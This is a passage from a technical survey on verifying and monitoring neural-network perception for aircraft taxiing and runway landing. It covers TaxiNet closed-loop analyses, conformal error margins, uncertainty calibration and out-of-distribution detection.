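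The method assumes that the scene is mostly flat and that nothing blocks the view. This is reasonable for a runway or a painted line but not for a truck or a person, because a moving camera sees a different side of them and different ground behind them, so the method suits landmarks better than obstacles. If the camera only rotates, its movement t is zero and the flat surface drops out of the formula, so the geometry is correct for any scene. But rotation also brings in parts of the scene that the original image doesn't contain, and the method has to fill them with black or copied pixels. The published benchmark tests also change only one angle or one direction of movement at a time, whereas several change at once when an aircraft taxis.

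The only lighting changes the proofs described here cover are those that affect the whole image uniformly. In principle, fog could be treated like camera movement, with its density as the single unknown, but the verifier would need the distance to whatever each pixel shows. Proofs for shadows and glare would require a model of the scene and the sun.

Another approach is to put an image generator in front of the network. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a generator turns five numbers into a small picture of a vehicle ahead. One number is the distance to the vehicle, and the other four control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks the estimate over a continuous range of distances, including those that a set of individual photographs would miss. The proof applies only to generated pictures, so it is useful for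 a real camera only if the generator can produce every view that matters. Researchers have built a similar combination for taxiing, in which the generator's inputs include the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error.

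## How perception errors affect the path of a taxiing aircraft

In a closed loop, the effect of a wrong estimate depends on how the aircraft moves over the following seconds, which proofs and tests on single images don't cover. Most research on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental network that Boeing developed for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A simple hand-written controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle.

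The name covers several networks, and a result for one does not carry over to another. The full version has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Some of the proofs below are for a tiny version that takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels.

### Once round the loop

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give the equations for a Cessna Caravan taxiing along a runway in the flight simulator X-Plane:

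φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v / L) Δt tan φ

Here p is the distance from the centreline in metres, θ is the heading error and φ is the steering angle. All three are positive to the right. The angles θ and φ are in degrees in the first equation, while the third equation gives the change in heading in radians. The speed v is 5 metres per second, the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 metres, and Δt is the time step.

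Suppose the aircraft is exactly on the centreline and pointing straight along it, but the network reports that it is 3 metres too far right. The controller steers 2.2 degrees left. If the network makes a new estimate once a second, the aircraft has by then turned 2.2 degrees left and moved 10 centimetres off the line. If the second estimate is correct, the controller steers 1 degree right and the aircraft begins to straighten. If the network instead keeps adding 3 metres to the true position, the aircraft keeps moving left:

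| Seconds since the error began | Distance off the line, one-second error | Distance off the line, lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 2 | 0.24 m | 0.34 m |
| 4 | 0.34 m | 1.00 m |
| 6 | 0.30 m | 1.63 m |
| 10 | 0.16 m | 2.48 m |
| 20 | 0.01 m | 2.99 m |

With the lasting error, the aircraft settles 3 metres left of the line, where the network outputs a distance of zero and the controller stops correcting. A constant heading error of 5 degrees also shifts the aircraft by about 3 metres (0.44 × 5 / 0.74 = 2.97).

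Twenty wrong estimates scattered over a long taxi would each move this aircraft about a third of a metre, but twenty in a row would move it 3 metres in total.

A perception error that steers the aircraft away from the centreline can also make later estimates worse, just when the aircraft needs good ones. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, divided the taxiway into five bands and counted how often the full-size TaxiNet chose the right one. It did so in 84% of images from the middle band, but in only 25% and 36% of images from the two outer bands. They suggest this is because most training images show an aircraft following the centreline.

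### Searching for conditions that cause failures

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches a simulator for situations in which a system breaks its requirements. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

The situations came from a program in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes. The program gives each feature of a scene a range or a probability, and VerifAI picks values and sends them to X-Plane. The time of day was between 6 am and 6 pm, and it rained in a third of the runs, always with a type of cloud that can bring rain. The aircraft started up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and up to 30 degrees off course. Because it could start off the centreline,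 it had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of it and then had to stay within that distance until the run ended at 30 seconds. VerifAI also recorded the margin by which each run passed or failed, which a search method can use to move towards more dangerous conditions.

The aircraft using TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 randomly sampled runs and left the runway in 9.1% of them.

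To find the causes, Fremont and colleagues plotted the margin against each feature of the scene. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and the markings disappear. Its poor performance on clear afternoons was harder to explain, because the runway is bright and easy to see then. Comparing images from different times, the researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

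They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run then passed, so the network's errors had caused all the failures. A more tolerant controller might still have avoided some of them.

They then retrained the network on new images from the Scenic program, keeping the training set the same size:

| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
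|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

The last version still strayed by several metres at the crossing, and it did worse than the other two retrained versions over the rest of the runway. Adding images of the crossing to an already retrained network cut its success rate from 82% to 73%. Fixing one known failure can therefore cause others. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough, and that TaxiNet is a simple prototype that nobody intends to deploy.

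These percentages do not measure how often real taxiing fails, because few aircraft start 8 metres off the centreline and 30 degrees off course. The retrained networks also had an advantage because their training images came from the same runway and Scenic program as the test.

A search can also miss a problem because of how its designers describe the scene. Fremont and colleagues dropped tyre marks from the search after finding that a mark on the runway had almost no effect. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) point out in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* that the aircraft may recover from errors caused by a small patch of skid marks, while a long stretch could take it off the runway. The two columns of the earlier table differ in the same way.

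### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Searching for failures can't prove that none remain. To get a proof, Katz and colleagues put an image generator in front of the tiny TaxiNet, as others have done for a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle. They trained the generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to tell generated images from training images, and the generator learns to make images realistic enough that the second network can't.

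The generator takes four numbers: the aircraft's position and heading error, and two latent variables that represent whatever else changes the picture, such as where the centreline dashes fall. The combined network maps these four numbers to a steering angle and is small enough for a verifier to analyse.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 128 by 128 cells. For each cell, the verifier calculated the lowest and highest steering angle over all states in the cell and all allowed latent values. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could be in one step later. If no sequence of these steps leads from a cell to the edge of the runway, the aircraft is safe from any starting point in that cell. They report a guarantee that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and brings it close to the centre within a few seconds.

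The verifier allows the worst latent values at every step, so the proof covers lasting errors as well as brief ones, but only errors that generated images can cause. The generator learned from 10,000 X-Plane images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, so it can't produce a crossing that is not on that stretch. To check its range, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. This measures how well the generator covers the simulator's images, but not how well those images cover what a real camera would record.

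The method also overestimates where the aircraft can go. Within a cell, an aircraft on the left steers further right than one on the right, but the method combines every position with every steering angle and then rounds the result up to whole cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) illustrates this with a grid of nine cells. After two steps the method counts all nine as reachable, although the states that the aircraft can really reach would fill fewer than three. Cai, Fan and Bak added the equations of motion to the network and calculated several steps at once before rounding. In the taxiing example, the old method's reachable region was 175% larger than theirs.

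Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, improved the generator. The latent variables in a GAN have no physical meaning, so a proof over a range of their values doesn't correspond to any stated range of conditions. Their generator uses latent variables that represent physical quantities, such as the lighting. A version with 50,000 weights also reproduced unseen taxiing images more accurately than a GAN with 2.76 million weights, with a typical pixel error of 0.037 compared with 0.041. For taxiing, they tested only the quality of the images and did not repeat the proof. Their images also come from simulators, and they note that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera.

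### Replacing perception with a table of errors

Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled the network's errors as probabilities, without modelling images. They ran the full-size TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and counted how often it reported each position band and heading for each true one. When the aircraft was pointing straight, for example, the network reported straight in 67.5% of images, left in 30.4% and right in 2.1%. These shares become probabilities in a model where the aircraft moves in steps, and the program PRISM calculates the chance that it leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. The calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, regardless of the network's size.

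According to the published probabilities, an aircraft that starts on the centreline and points straight gets an unnecessary turn command at the first step 39% of the time, and has about a 1% chance of having turned too far by the second step. The numbers are high partly because the model is coarse. It has only three steering commands and three headings, and a single turn can move the aircraft into the next band. These probabilities are more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for predicting accidents.

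Păsăreanu and colleagues compared results with and without a runtime guard, a check that rejects an image when the activity of certain neurons matches a pattern associated with large errors. The guard passed 82% of the images, and the share of correct headings among those was 76%, up from 70% without the guard. The calculated risk also fell. In their model, the aircraft aborts the taxi after ten rejected images in a row, which they found to be very unlikely.

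The analysis explicitly assumes that the images are independent samples that represent real operation, and that conditions do not change over time. The model also treats successive errors as independent, although one cause can last for many images, as with trackers. Under this assumption, five false reports of "pointing left" in a row have a probability of 0.304⁵, or about 0.3%. If a shadow that stays in view causes all five, the probability could be close to 30%. The calculated chance of ten rejected images in a row is unreliable for the same reason.

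Separate tables for different conditions reduce this problem. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses separate tables for bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight, an excerpt from these tables lists 964 correct estimates and 44 with one particular wrong heading in bright conditions, compared with 499 correct estimates and 621 with that wrong heading in dark conditions. A combined table would make this look like an occasional error in any light, when it is a frequent error that lasts as long as the darkness.

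Another option is to sample complete runs instead of single images. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline, pointing 10 degrees away from it. With perfect estimates, the steering law would bring the aircraft to within a metre of the centreline over the next 100 metres. With the noise, the likelihood of doing this was below 90%. The method needs only 381 samples to reach such a result, but each result applies to only one starting point and one kind of noise.

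### Working out what the network must get right

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues from NASA, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, examines which network outputs would keep the aircraft safe. The researchers modelled only the controller and the aircraft's motion, and let the network's estimates be arbitrarily wrong. An algorithm then found and removed every sequence of estimates that leads to an accident. The remaining sequences form the "weakest assumption", the least demanding condition on the network that still guarantees safety.

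Some perception errors still lead the controller to steer correctly. In a model with three position bands and three headings, the network has nine possible outputs. If the aircraft is in the right-hand band and pointing right, only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway, and three of the nine outputs make the controller turn left. These include the correct output and "middle band, pointing right", which has the wrong position. The output "right-hand band, pointing left" is unsafe even though its position is correct, because the controller would go straight on. Testers could use rules about which outputs are safe in each situation to count only the errors that can cause an accident, whereas an ordinary accuracy score counts all errors equally.

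The assumption can also serve as an onboard monitor that stops the aircraft when the network's outputs violate the assumption. The monitor needs seven states for the nine-output model. With 101 position bands, it needs 301 states and the algorithm takes 82 seconds to build it. Analysis with PRISM confirmed that the modeled aircraft never breaks the safety rules when it has the monitor. But the chance that the monitor stops the aircraft approaches 100% as the taxi gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network.

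The guarantee holds for any camera and any weather because the monitor doesn't depend on the estimates being right. Its seven states are the seven safe combinations of position and heading that the model aircraft can reach, and it calculates where the aircraft is from the starting point and the steering commands so far. The guarantee therefore assumes that the aircraft moves as the model predicts. A real aircraft also responds to wind, a slippery surface and uneven tyres, so its true position would gradually drift from the calculated one.

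### NASA's statistical analysis and monitoring

He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, analysed a similar centreline-tracking system with NASA's SYSAI tool. SYSAI simulates a run, fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next starting point where the model's prediction is most uncertain or close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Choosing runs this way saves a lot of time, because each run down the runway takes about three minutes.

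Almost no runs succeeded when the allowed deviation was 30 feet (9 metres), about half succeeded at 40 feet, and all succeeded at 50 feet. Runs that started left of the centreline succeeded much more often than those that started right of it. The training data, the camera's position or the controller could explain this difference.

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, a later study by He and Schumann, compared two networks for the same task. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other had large errors far out on the opposite side. Both worked satisfactorily in the full system because the controller compensated for their errors. A test of the whole system can therefore hide a weakness that would appear with a different controller. Analysis with SYSAI also showed that one set of training runs always began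 at the start of the runway, so the set did not cover aircraft entering halfway along.

The analysis results set the limits for R2U2, a program that checks time-based rules while the aircraft is moving. If a rule fails, a switch can hand over to the other network or to a simpler trusted system. One rule raises an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts for about 10 seconds. The rule correctly ignores brief errors, but an aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees off course moves 8.7 metres sideways in 10 seconds.

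The rule would also miss the lasting error in the worked example, where the heading stays within 4 degrees of the centreline and the estimated distance shrinks to zero as the true distance grows. He and Schumann note that a monitor has no access to the true position during operation, and they add data from the navigation system. Without such an independent source, no rule about the network's outputs can detect a constant bias that looks like normal driving.

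Some newer designs intervene in the steering. *GUARDIAN* (2026) shows that small, deliberately chosen changes to the images can make the taxiing aircraft break its safety limits, and adds a filter to prevent this. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) uses the network's probabilities for 15 combinations of position and heading to identify a set of plausible combinations. A shield can then select a command that takes all of them into account.

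### From one straight runway to an airport

All of these results come from simulation, mostly X-Plane. The simulator was realistic enough to reveal the shadow problem, but its images have the same weakness as the synthetic runway images. In most of the studies, the aircraft also follows a straight line at a constant low speed. Taxiways at real airports curve, branch and cross, so an aircraft has to identify which line to follow as well as measure its distance from that line.

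These studies also include no moving obstacles. The closest comparison is a road-vehicle example from Akinwande and colleagues, in which a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. Its state also has only two numbers, distance and speed, and its camera images are 32 by 32 grey pixels. Of 10,000 cells, Akinwande and colleagues proved 6,536 safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The earlier method of Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 undecided. Classifying every cell took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

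A moving truck would add at least four numbers to the taxiing problem, two for its position and one each for its speed and direction. With 128 steps for each number, the grid would grow from 16,384 cells to 4.4 trillion. The generator would also have to produce images of every kind of truck, and the proof would need an assumption about what the driver does next.

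## Attaching an error bound to each runway position estimate

A controller that receives only a position from the network cannot distinguish a good estimate from a bad one. Several research groups have therefore built landing systems that output a likely error with each estimate, so the aircraft can reject a doubtful estimate or give it less weight.

### Confidence scores and calibration

A detector's confidence score for a box doesn't bound the error in the box's position. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that the score is the product of two outputs, one for whether the box contains any object and one for the object's class. A detector can therefore be right that a box contains a runway and still put a corner three pixels from where it should be. The score is also unreliable as a probability.

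A more useful output is a standard deviation, σ, for each coordinate of each runway corner. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of them should be smaller than σ and 95% smaller than 2σ. The network is calibrated if the observed shares match the predicted ones at every such margin. As an example, suppose a network outputs a σ of 1 pixel, but its errors really have a standard deviation of 1.2 pixels:

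| Margin | Errors beyond it, as predicted | Errors beyond it, as observed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 32% | 40% |
| 2 pixels | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| 3 pixels | 0.27% | 1.2% |
| 4 pixels | 0.006% | 0.09% |

Errors of more than one pixel are slightly more common than predicted, but errors of more than four pixels are 14 times as common as predicted. Safety depends mostly on the large errors. These are also the hardest to check, because a calibrated network would produce an error above four pixels only about once in 16,000 coordinates.

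Developers can correct this kind of overconfidence by multiplying every σ by the same factor, here 1.2, chosen using images held back from training. Because calibration is an average, a network can be calibrated overall even if its σ is too small for distant runways and too large for near ones. A network that outputs the same large σ for every image can also be calibrated, but its output is of little use. Researchers therefore also measure sharpness, or how small the σ values are.

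### From runway corners to the aircraft's position

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Stanford University and A³ by Airbus. The system's network takes a 224-by-224-pixel crop containing the runway and produces a coarse grid of values for each of the runway's four corners. It converts each grid into probabilities that add up to 1, then estimates the corner's position by averaging the positions of the cells, weighted by these probabilities. The estimate can therefore be much finer than the grid. For example, if two neighbouring cells have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the estimate is a quarter of the way from the first to the second.

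The network also outputs a σ for each coordinate. Nobody can label an image with the correct σ, so the network learns it through the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. For one coordinate with error e, the loss is, apart from a constant,

e² / (2σ²) + ln σ

For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 if σ is 1, 1.2 if σ is 2 and 1.5 if σ is 4. The first term penalises a σ that is too small, and the second penalises one that is too large. The loss is therefore lowest when σ matches the typical size of the error.

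Conventional software then searches for the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the network's estimates of the four corners. For each candidate, it calculates where the real corners would appear in the image and compares those positions with the estimates, giving less weight to coordinates with a large σ.

Valentin and colleagues trained the network on 10,093 images from LARD and validated it on 1,261. The average error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels, depending on which of three standard networks they built on. With a more conventional final layer, the error was 1.5 to 10.6 pixels. They checked the calibration of the smallest network and found it slightly overconfident, so they suggest increasing every σ by about 20%, which matches the mismatch in the table.

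These results are probably better than the system would achieve at a new airport. Valentin and colleagues split LARD's training images at random, so the validation images show runways the network was trained on. They also cropped each image around the true runway, so the results exclude errors by the detector that would normally find the runway. And 1,261 images contain only about 10,000 corner coordinates, too few to check the predicted rate of errors above 4σ.

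In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Airbus researchers Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) left a trained network unchanged and added a second set of outputs for the uncertainty of each corner, so the original predictions don't have to be validated again. They tested calibration on an internal landing dataset, with reference positions from differential GPS. The uncertainties were well calibrated in the image but less so after conversion into aircraft position. The researchers say this is because a small pixel error at long range has a large effect that their linear approximation doesn't capture well, and because the conversion assumes that the camera's position and lens settings are known exactly.

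In their tests on everyday photographs of people, large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts. They trace this partly to a training loss under which very large errors have almost no influence, so training does little to correct them.

### A consistency test from satellite navigation

A network can also output a small σ for a corner estimate that is badly wrong. To catch such cases, Valentin and colleagues adapted receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. A receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three position coordinates and its clock error. If it receives signals from more than four satellites, it can check whether they are all consistent with one position.

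Four runway corners give eight measurements, and the aircraft's position and attitude are six unknowns, so two measurements are left over for checking. The test statistic is

T = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

where rᵢ is the difference between a coordinate from the network and the same coordinate calculated from the best-fitting position and attitude. If the errors match their σ, T follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the probability that it exceeds a threshold t by chance is e^(−t/2). For one false alarm in 100,000 images, the threshold is about 23. The system rejects any image with a higher T. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round, but the text describes it correctly.)

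The test depends on good calibration. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 means one false alarm about every three hours. If every σ is too small by a factor of 1.2, T is 1.44 times too large and there are about 12 false alarms an hour. If σ is too large, the test misses more faults. Valentin and colleagues also say this, but then contradict themselves by recommending a slight overestimate of σ to keep the test sensitive.

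On the validation images, T closely followed the expected distribution. The researchers simulated a fault by shifting corner points by 184 metres, as if the network had mistaken something else for the far end of the runway. The values of T for these cases were clearly separate from the normal ones. They tested only this kind of artificial fault and report no detection rate for real mistakes by the network.

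### Errors that leave the corners consistent

The test detects disagreement between the corners, so it can't detect an error that a different aircraft position or attitude would explain. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, express this with a matrix H, which describes how each corner coordinate changes when the aircraft moves or turns:

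r = (I − HH⁺)(noise + fault)

Here r is the list of remaining differences, each divided by its σ. I is the identity matrix, and H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of H. The factor I − HH⁺ removes everything that looks like a movement or turn of the aircraft, so a fault that looks like one changes the position estimate but does not change r.

Suppose an airport has two identical parallel runways 300 metres apart. The aircraft is approaching the left one, but the network marks the corners of the right one with perfect accuracy. The marked corners are consistent with each other, so T is close to zero, and σ may well be small. The system calculates that the aircraft is 300 metres too far left and steers it towards the wrong runway.

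A taxiway can have the same effect. One that is 22.5 metres wide and 1,500 metres long looks exactly like a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long seen from twice as far away and twice as high. A taxiway with different proportions doesn't match the runway exactly from any position, so the test may reject it if the mismatch is large compared with σ.

Inertial sensors can supply the aircraft's attitude, which leaves only the three position coordinates unknown and exposes corner errors that would otherwise look like a turn of the aircraft. This doesn't help if the network picks the parallel runway by mistake, because the corners would appear in exactly the same places in the image if the aircraft really were 300 metres further left. The first LARD dataset covers only airports with a single runway, as Bougacha and colleagues note, so tests on it can't show how often a network makes this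 mistake.

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues also calculate how large an undetected error could be. Their "protection level" is a bound on position error that is meant to hold, with a stated probability, even if one of the corners is faulty and the test has missed it:

protection level = g × λ + k × σₚ

In the first term, which covers the fault, λ is the size of fault that the test would still miss with a small, fixed probability, and g is the position error per unit of λ for the most harmful fault. In the second term, which covers ordinary noise, σₚ is the standard deviation of the position and k is a multiplier set by the required probability. If the protection level exceeds the largest error the operation can tolerate, the aircraft must use other instruments.

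For a simulated runway 3 kilometres long, with 1 pixel of noise and an allowed risk of 10⁻⁵, the calculated protection level along the runway was more than 700 metres at a distance of 2 kilometres. It was this large because, on a straight approach, moving forward changes the image in almost the same way as tilting the nose. When the aircraft's attitude was known, the protection level fell to less than 140 metres along the runway, about 2.5 metres to the side and about 6 metres vertically.

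Using more points also tightens the bound. At 1 kilometre, the bound along the runway fell from over 400 metres with four points to under 26 metres with 30. But the simulation added independent noise to each point. In a real image, blur or glare is likely to affect neighbouring points in the same way, and Valentin and colleagues warn that the consistency test gets worse as errors become correlated.

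The weakest part of the calculation is the probability of a fault. Satellite operators have historical records of faults, but nobody has comparable data for runway corners. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner is faulty in one image out of 10,000, independently of the others. The probability of two faulty corners is then about 6 in 100 million, which is low enough to ignore, and the method can't cover that case with only four corners. But a network that misidentifies the far end of the runway gets two corners wrong together, and Valentin and colleagues call this a common failure. If it happened in one image out of 10,000, its probability would be ten times the total allowed risk. The consistency test might catch many of these cases, as it did with the 184-metre shift, but the protection level would not cover those it missed.

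### Conformal prediction for runway boxes

Conformal prediction produces an error margin without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. It works with any trained detector and needs labelled calibration images that the detector was not trained on.

For the left edge of a runway box, the developer first measures how far the true edge lies outside the predicted one in each calibration image. This number is the score, and it is negative if the predicted box already extends past the true edge. The developer then sorts the n scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

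⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the allowed failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. In operation, the system moves the left edge of every new box outward by that amount.

If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 999 calibration images, the new score is one of 1,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the largest, so a margin equal to the largest calibration score is enough with a probability of 99.9%. With fewer than 999 images, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so no finite margin has this guarantee. With exactly 999, a single badly labelled image can determine the margin for every future landing.

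The 99.9% is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that actual coverage, the share of cases in which the margin is large enough, can fall below the target. With 999 images, the true failure rate has a 37% chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 and a 5% chance of exceeding 3 in 1,000. To be 95% sure that it is below 1 in 1,000, the developer needs about 3,000 images, the same number the rule of three gives.

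All four sides of a box have to be far enough out to enclose the runway. Zouzou and colleagues divide the allowed failure rate equally between the sides, which raises the minimum number of images for a 99.9% guarantee to 3,999. A developer could avoid this increase by giving each box a single score, such as its worst error on any side.

They applied the method to two small YOLO detectors on LARD images. Since the next network looks for the corners only inside the box, they introduced a stricter version of average precision, in which a box is correct only if it overlaps the runway well and contains all of it. The target was only 70%:

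| | Original detectors | With conformal margins |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average precision | 97–98% | 93–97% |
| Strict average precision | about 1% | 53–57% |
| Boxes that contain the whole runway | not reported | 74–77% |

The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side and made the boxes 11% to 16% larger in each direction. Coverage was above the target, probably because dividing the failure rate between four sides is conservative. The strict scores look low because a box that cuts off part of the runway counts as both a miss and a false alarm. If 75% of boxes are correct, precision and recall are both about 75%, and multiplying them gives 56%.

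The experiment shows that the method works as intended on this dataset, but a system that may cut off part of the runway in three in ten images is far from usable. LARD's whole test set has 2,315 images, too few for a 99.9% guarantee with the four-way division. Larger margins also make the crop less precise, and no margin helps if the detector doesn't find the runway.

### One difficult airport, or fog

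The conformal guarantee requires exchangeable data, meaning the new image could have been any one of the calibration images. Successive images from one approach don't meet this condition well, so a developer who needs 999 examples should count approaches rather than video frames.

Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average. If an airport receives 1% of all landings, the margin could fail in 10% of the images there and never elsewhere, and overall coverage would still be 99.9%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a classifier can likewise meet a 90% target while failing systematically on unfamiliar cases.

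Coverage also drops if the aircraft starts flying to the difficult airport more often. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that this happens whenever operation includes more hard cases than calibration did. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), changing only the mix of classes in the test data broke the guarantee. If the developer knows the new mix, weighting the calibration images to match it restores the guarantee.

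A separate margin for each airport would solve the problem for airports with enough data. At 999 calibration images per airport, the 260 airports in LARD 2.0 would need about 260,000 images, and a newly added airport would have no margin until someone had collected images there.

Fog changes the errors, so a margin calibrated on clear images is not guaranteed to hold in fog. Coverage can fall far below its target when the data change. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an example with tabular data from the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage was between 84% and 99.9% in validation, near the 90% target, but ranged from 12% to 100% on later data.

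The predicted σ has the same weakness, because the network learns it from its errors on familiar images. Klushyn and colleagues ran their calibrated system on a foggy landing at Charlotte, North Carolina. The system failed on several images, and σ did not consistently increase on those images. A navigation filter that relied on σ would have given those bad positions too much weight. Klushyn and colleagues conclude that the system needs a separate way to recognise such conditions. Dario and colleagues likewise treat checks on operating conditions and on unfamiliar images as separate from checks on the network's output.

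## Recognising images the network was not prepared for

A runtime monitor decides, for each image during operation, whether the aircraft may use the network's output. It can try to answer three questions: whether the aircraft is inside the operational design domain (ODD), whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the network is likely to be wrong on it. The answers can differ, as in these three imaginary landings in clear daylight:

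| Landing | Inside the ODD? | Image like the training data? | Network right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2° to the side of the centreline, where the limit is 4° | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inside the limits, with red desert sand around the runway | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inside the limits, ordinary surroundings, but the box is around a parallel taxiway | Yes | Yes | No |

An image unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call an image out-of-model-scope if the network gets it wrong. They argue that safety depends on whether the network is wrong, and that resemblance to the training data is only a vague substitute for this. When they brightened everyday photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. These figures don't show at which step the photographs became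 out-of-distribution.

They also tested the best the substitute could do, using the known labels to simulate a perfect out-of-distribution detector in 54 combinations of a network and a set of unfamiliar images. When those images showed new kinds of object, which the network could not classify correctly, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most combinations. The missed errors were all on familiar images.

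That percentage depends on the mix of images and could be far higher in operation. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every unfamiliar one. In a test with 1,000 of each, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 1,000 of the 1,060 errors, or 94%. If only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, the network makes 100 errors on unfamiliar images and 594 on familiar ones in every 10,000 images. The same detector then catches only 14% of the errors.

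### Measuring the conditions

An ODD monitor compares measurements with fixed limits. For a landing system, Dario and colleagues use a monitor that checks the six values of the landing cone. They assume that satellite navigation supplies the aircraft's position and inertial sensors supply its attitude. These rules are simple enough to verify like conventional software, but the monitor can only check what the aircraft measures. LARD has no record of the weather for each image, so their monitor could not check it. A monitor that depends on satellite navigation also stops working when the satellite signal fails, which is when a vision system is most useful.

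Other measurements come from the image itself. Dario and colleagues calculate its brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (how varied its pixel values are). They fit a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images and reject any new image with an extreme value, for instance in the outermost 1%. Cima and colleagues suggest measuring parts of the image separately as well, since an aircraft against a dark hillside can be hard to see in an image of normal overall brightness. They also point out that brightening a dark image doesn't restore the detail it lost. A monitor that measures brightness after such a correction would miss the problem.

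A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and this check reduces them to four. An unusual value for any of the four means the image is unusual, but the check can miss other unusual images. For example, an image of a runway with a horse on it has almost the same brightness and edges as one of an empty runway.

### Distances between internal features

As an image passes through the network, each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, called features. Images that the network treats alike usually have similar features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, based a monitor on this. They ran the training images through a finished network, recorded the features f(x) just before the output, and calculated the average μ for each class. They also calculated one matrix Σ, the covariance,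 which describes how much the features vary around these averages and how they vary together. For a new image x, the monitor calculates the squared distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

It rejects the image if D is above a threshold. The matrix scales the distance by how much the features normally vary. If one feature typically varies by 1 and a second, independent feature by 0.1, a deviation of 1 adds 1 to D for the first feature and 100 for the second.

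In one test, a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles was shown pictures of house numbers, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. A monitor based on the network's output confidence rejected 32% of the house numbers. The distance alone rejected 55%, and a version that also altered each image slightly and then combined several layers rejected 96%.

Researchers still build on this formula. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes a version that first scales every feature vector to the same length. *MahaVar* (2026) also measures how much the distances to the different classes vary, but a detector whose only class is "runway" has just one distance, so there is no variation to measure.

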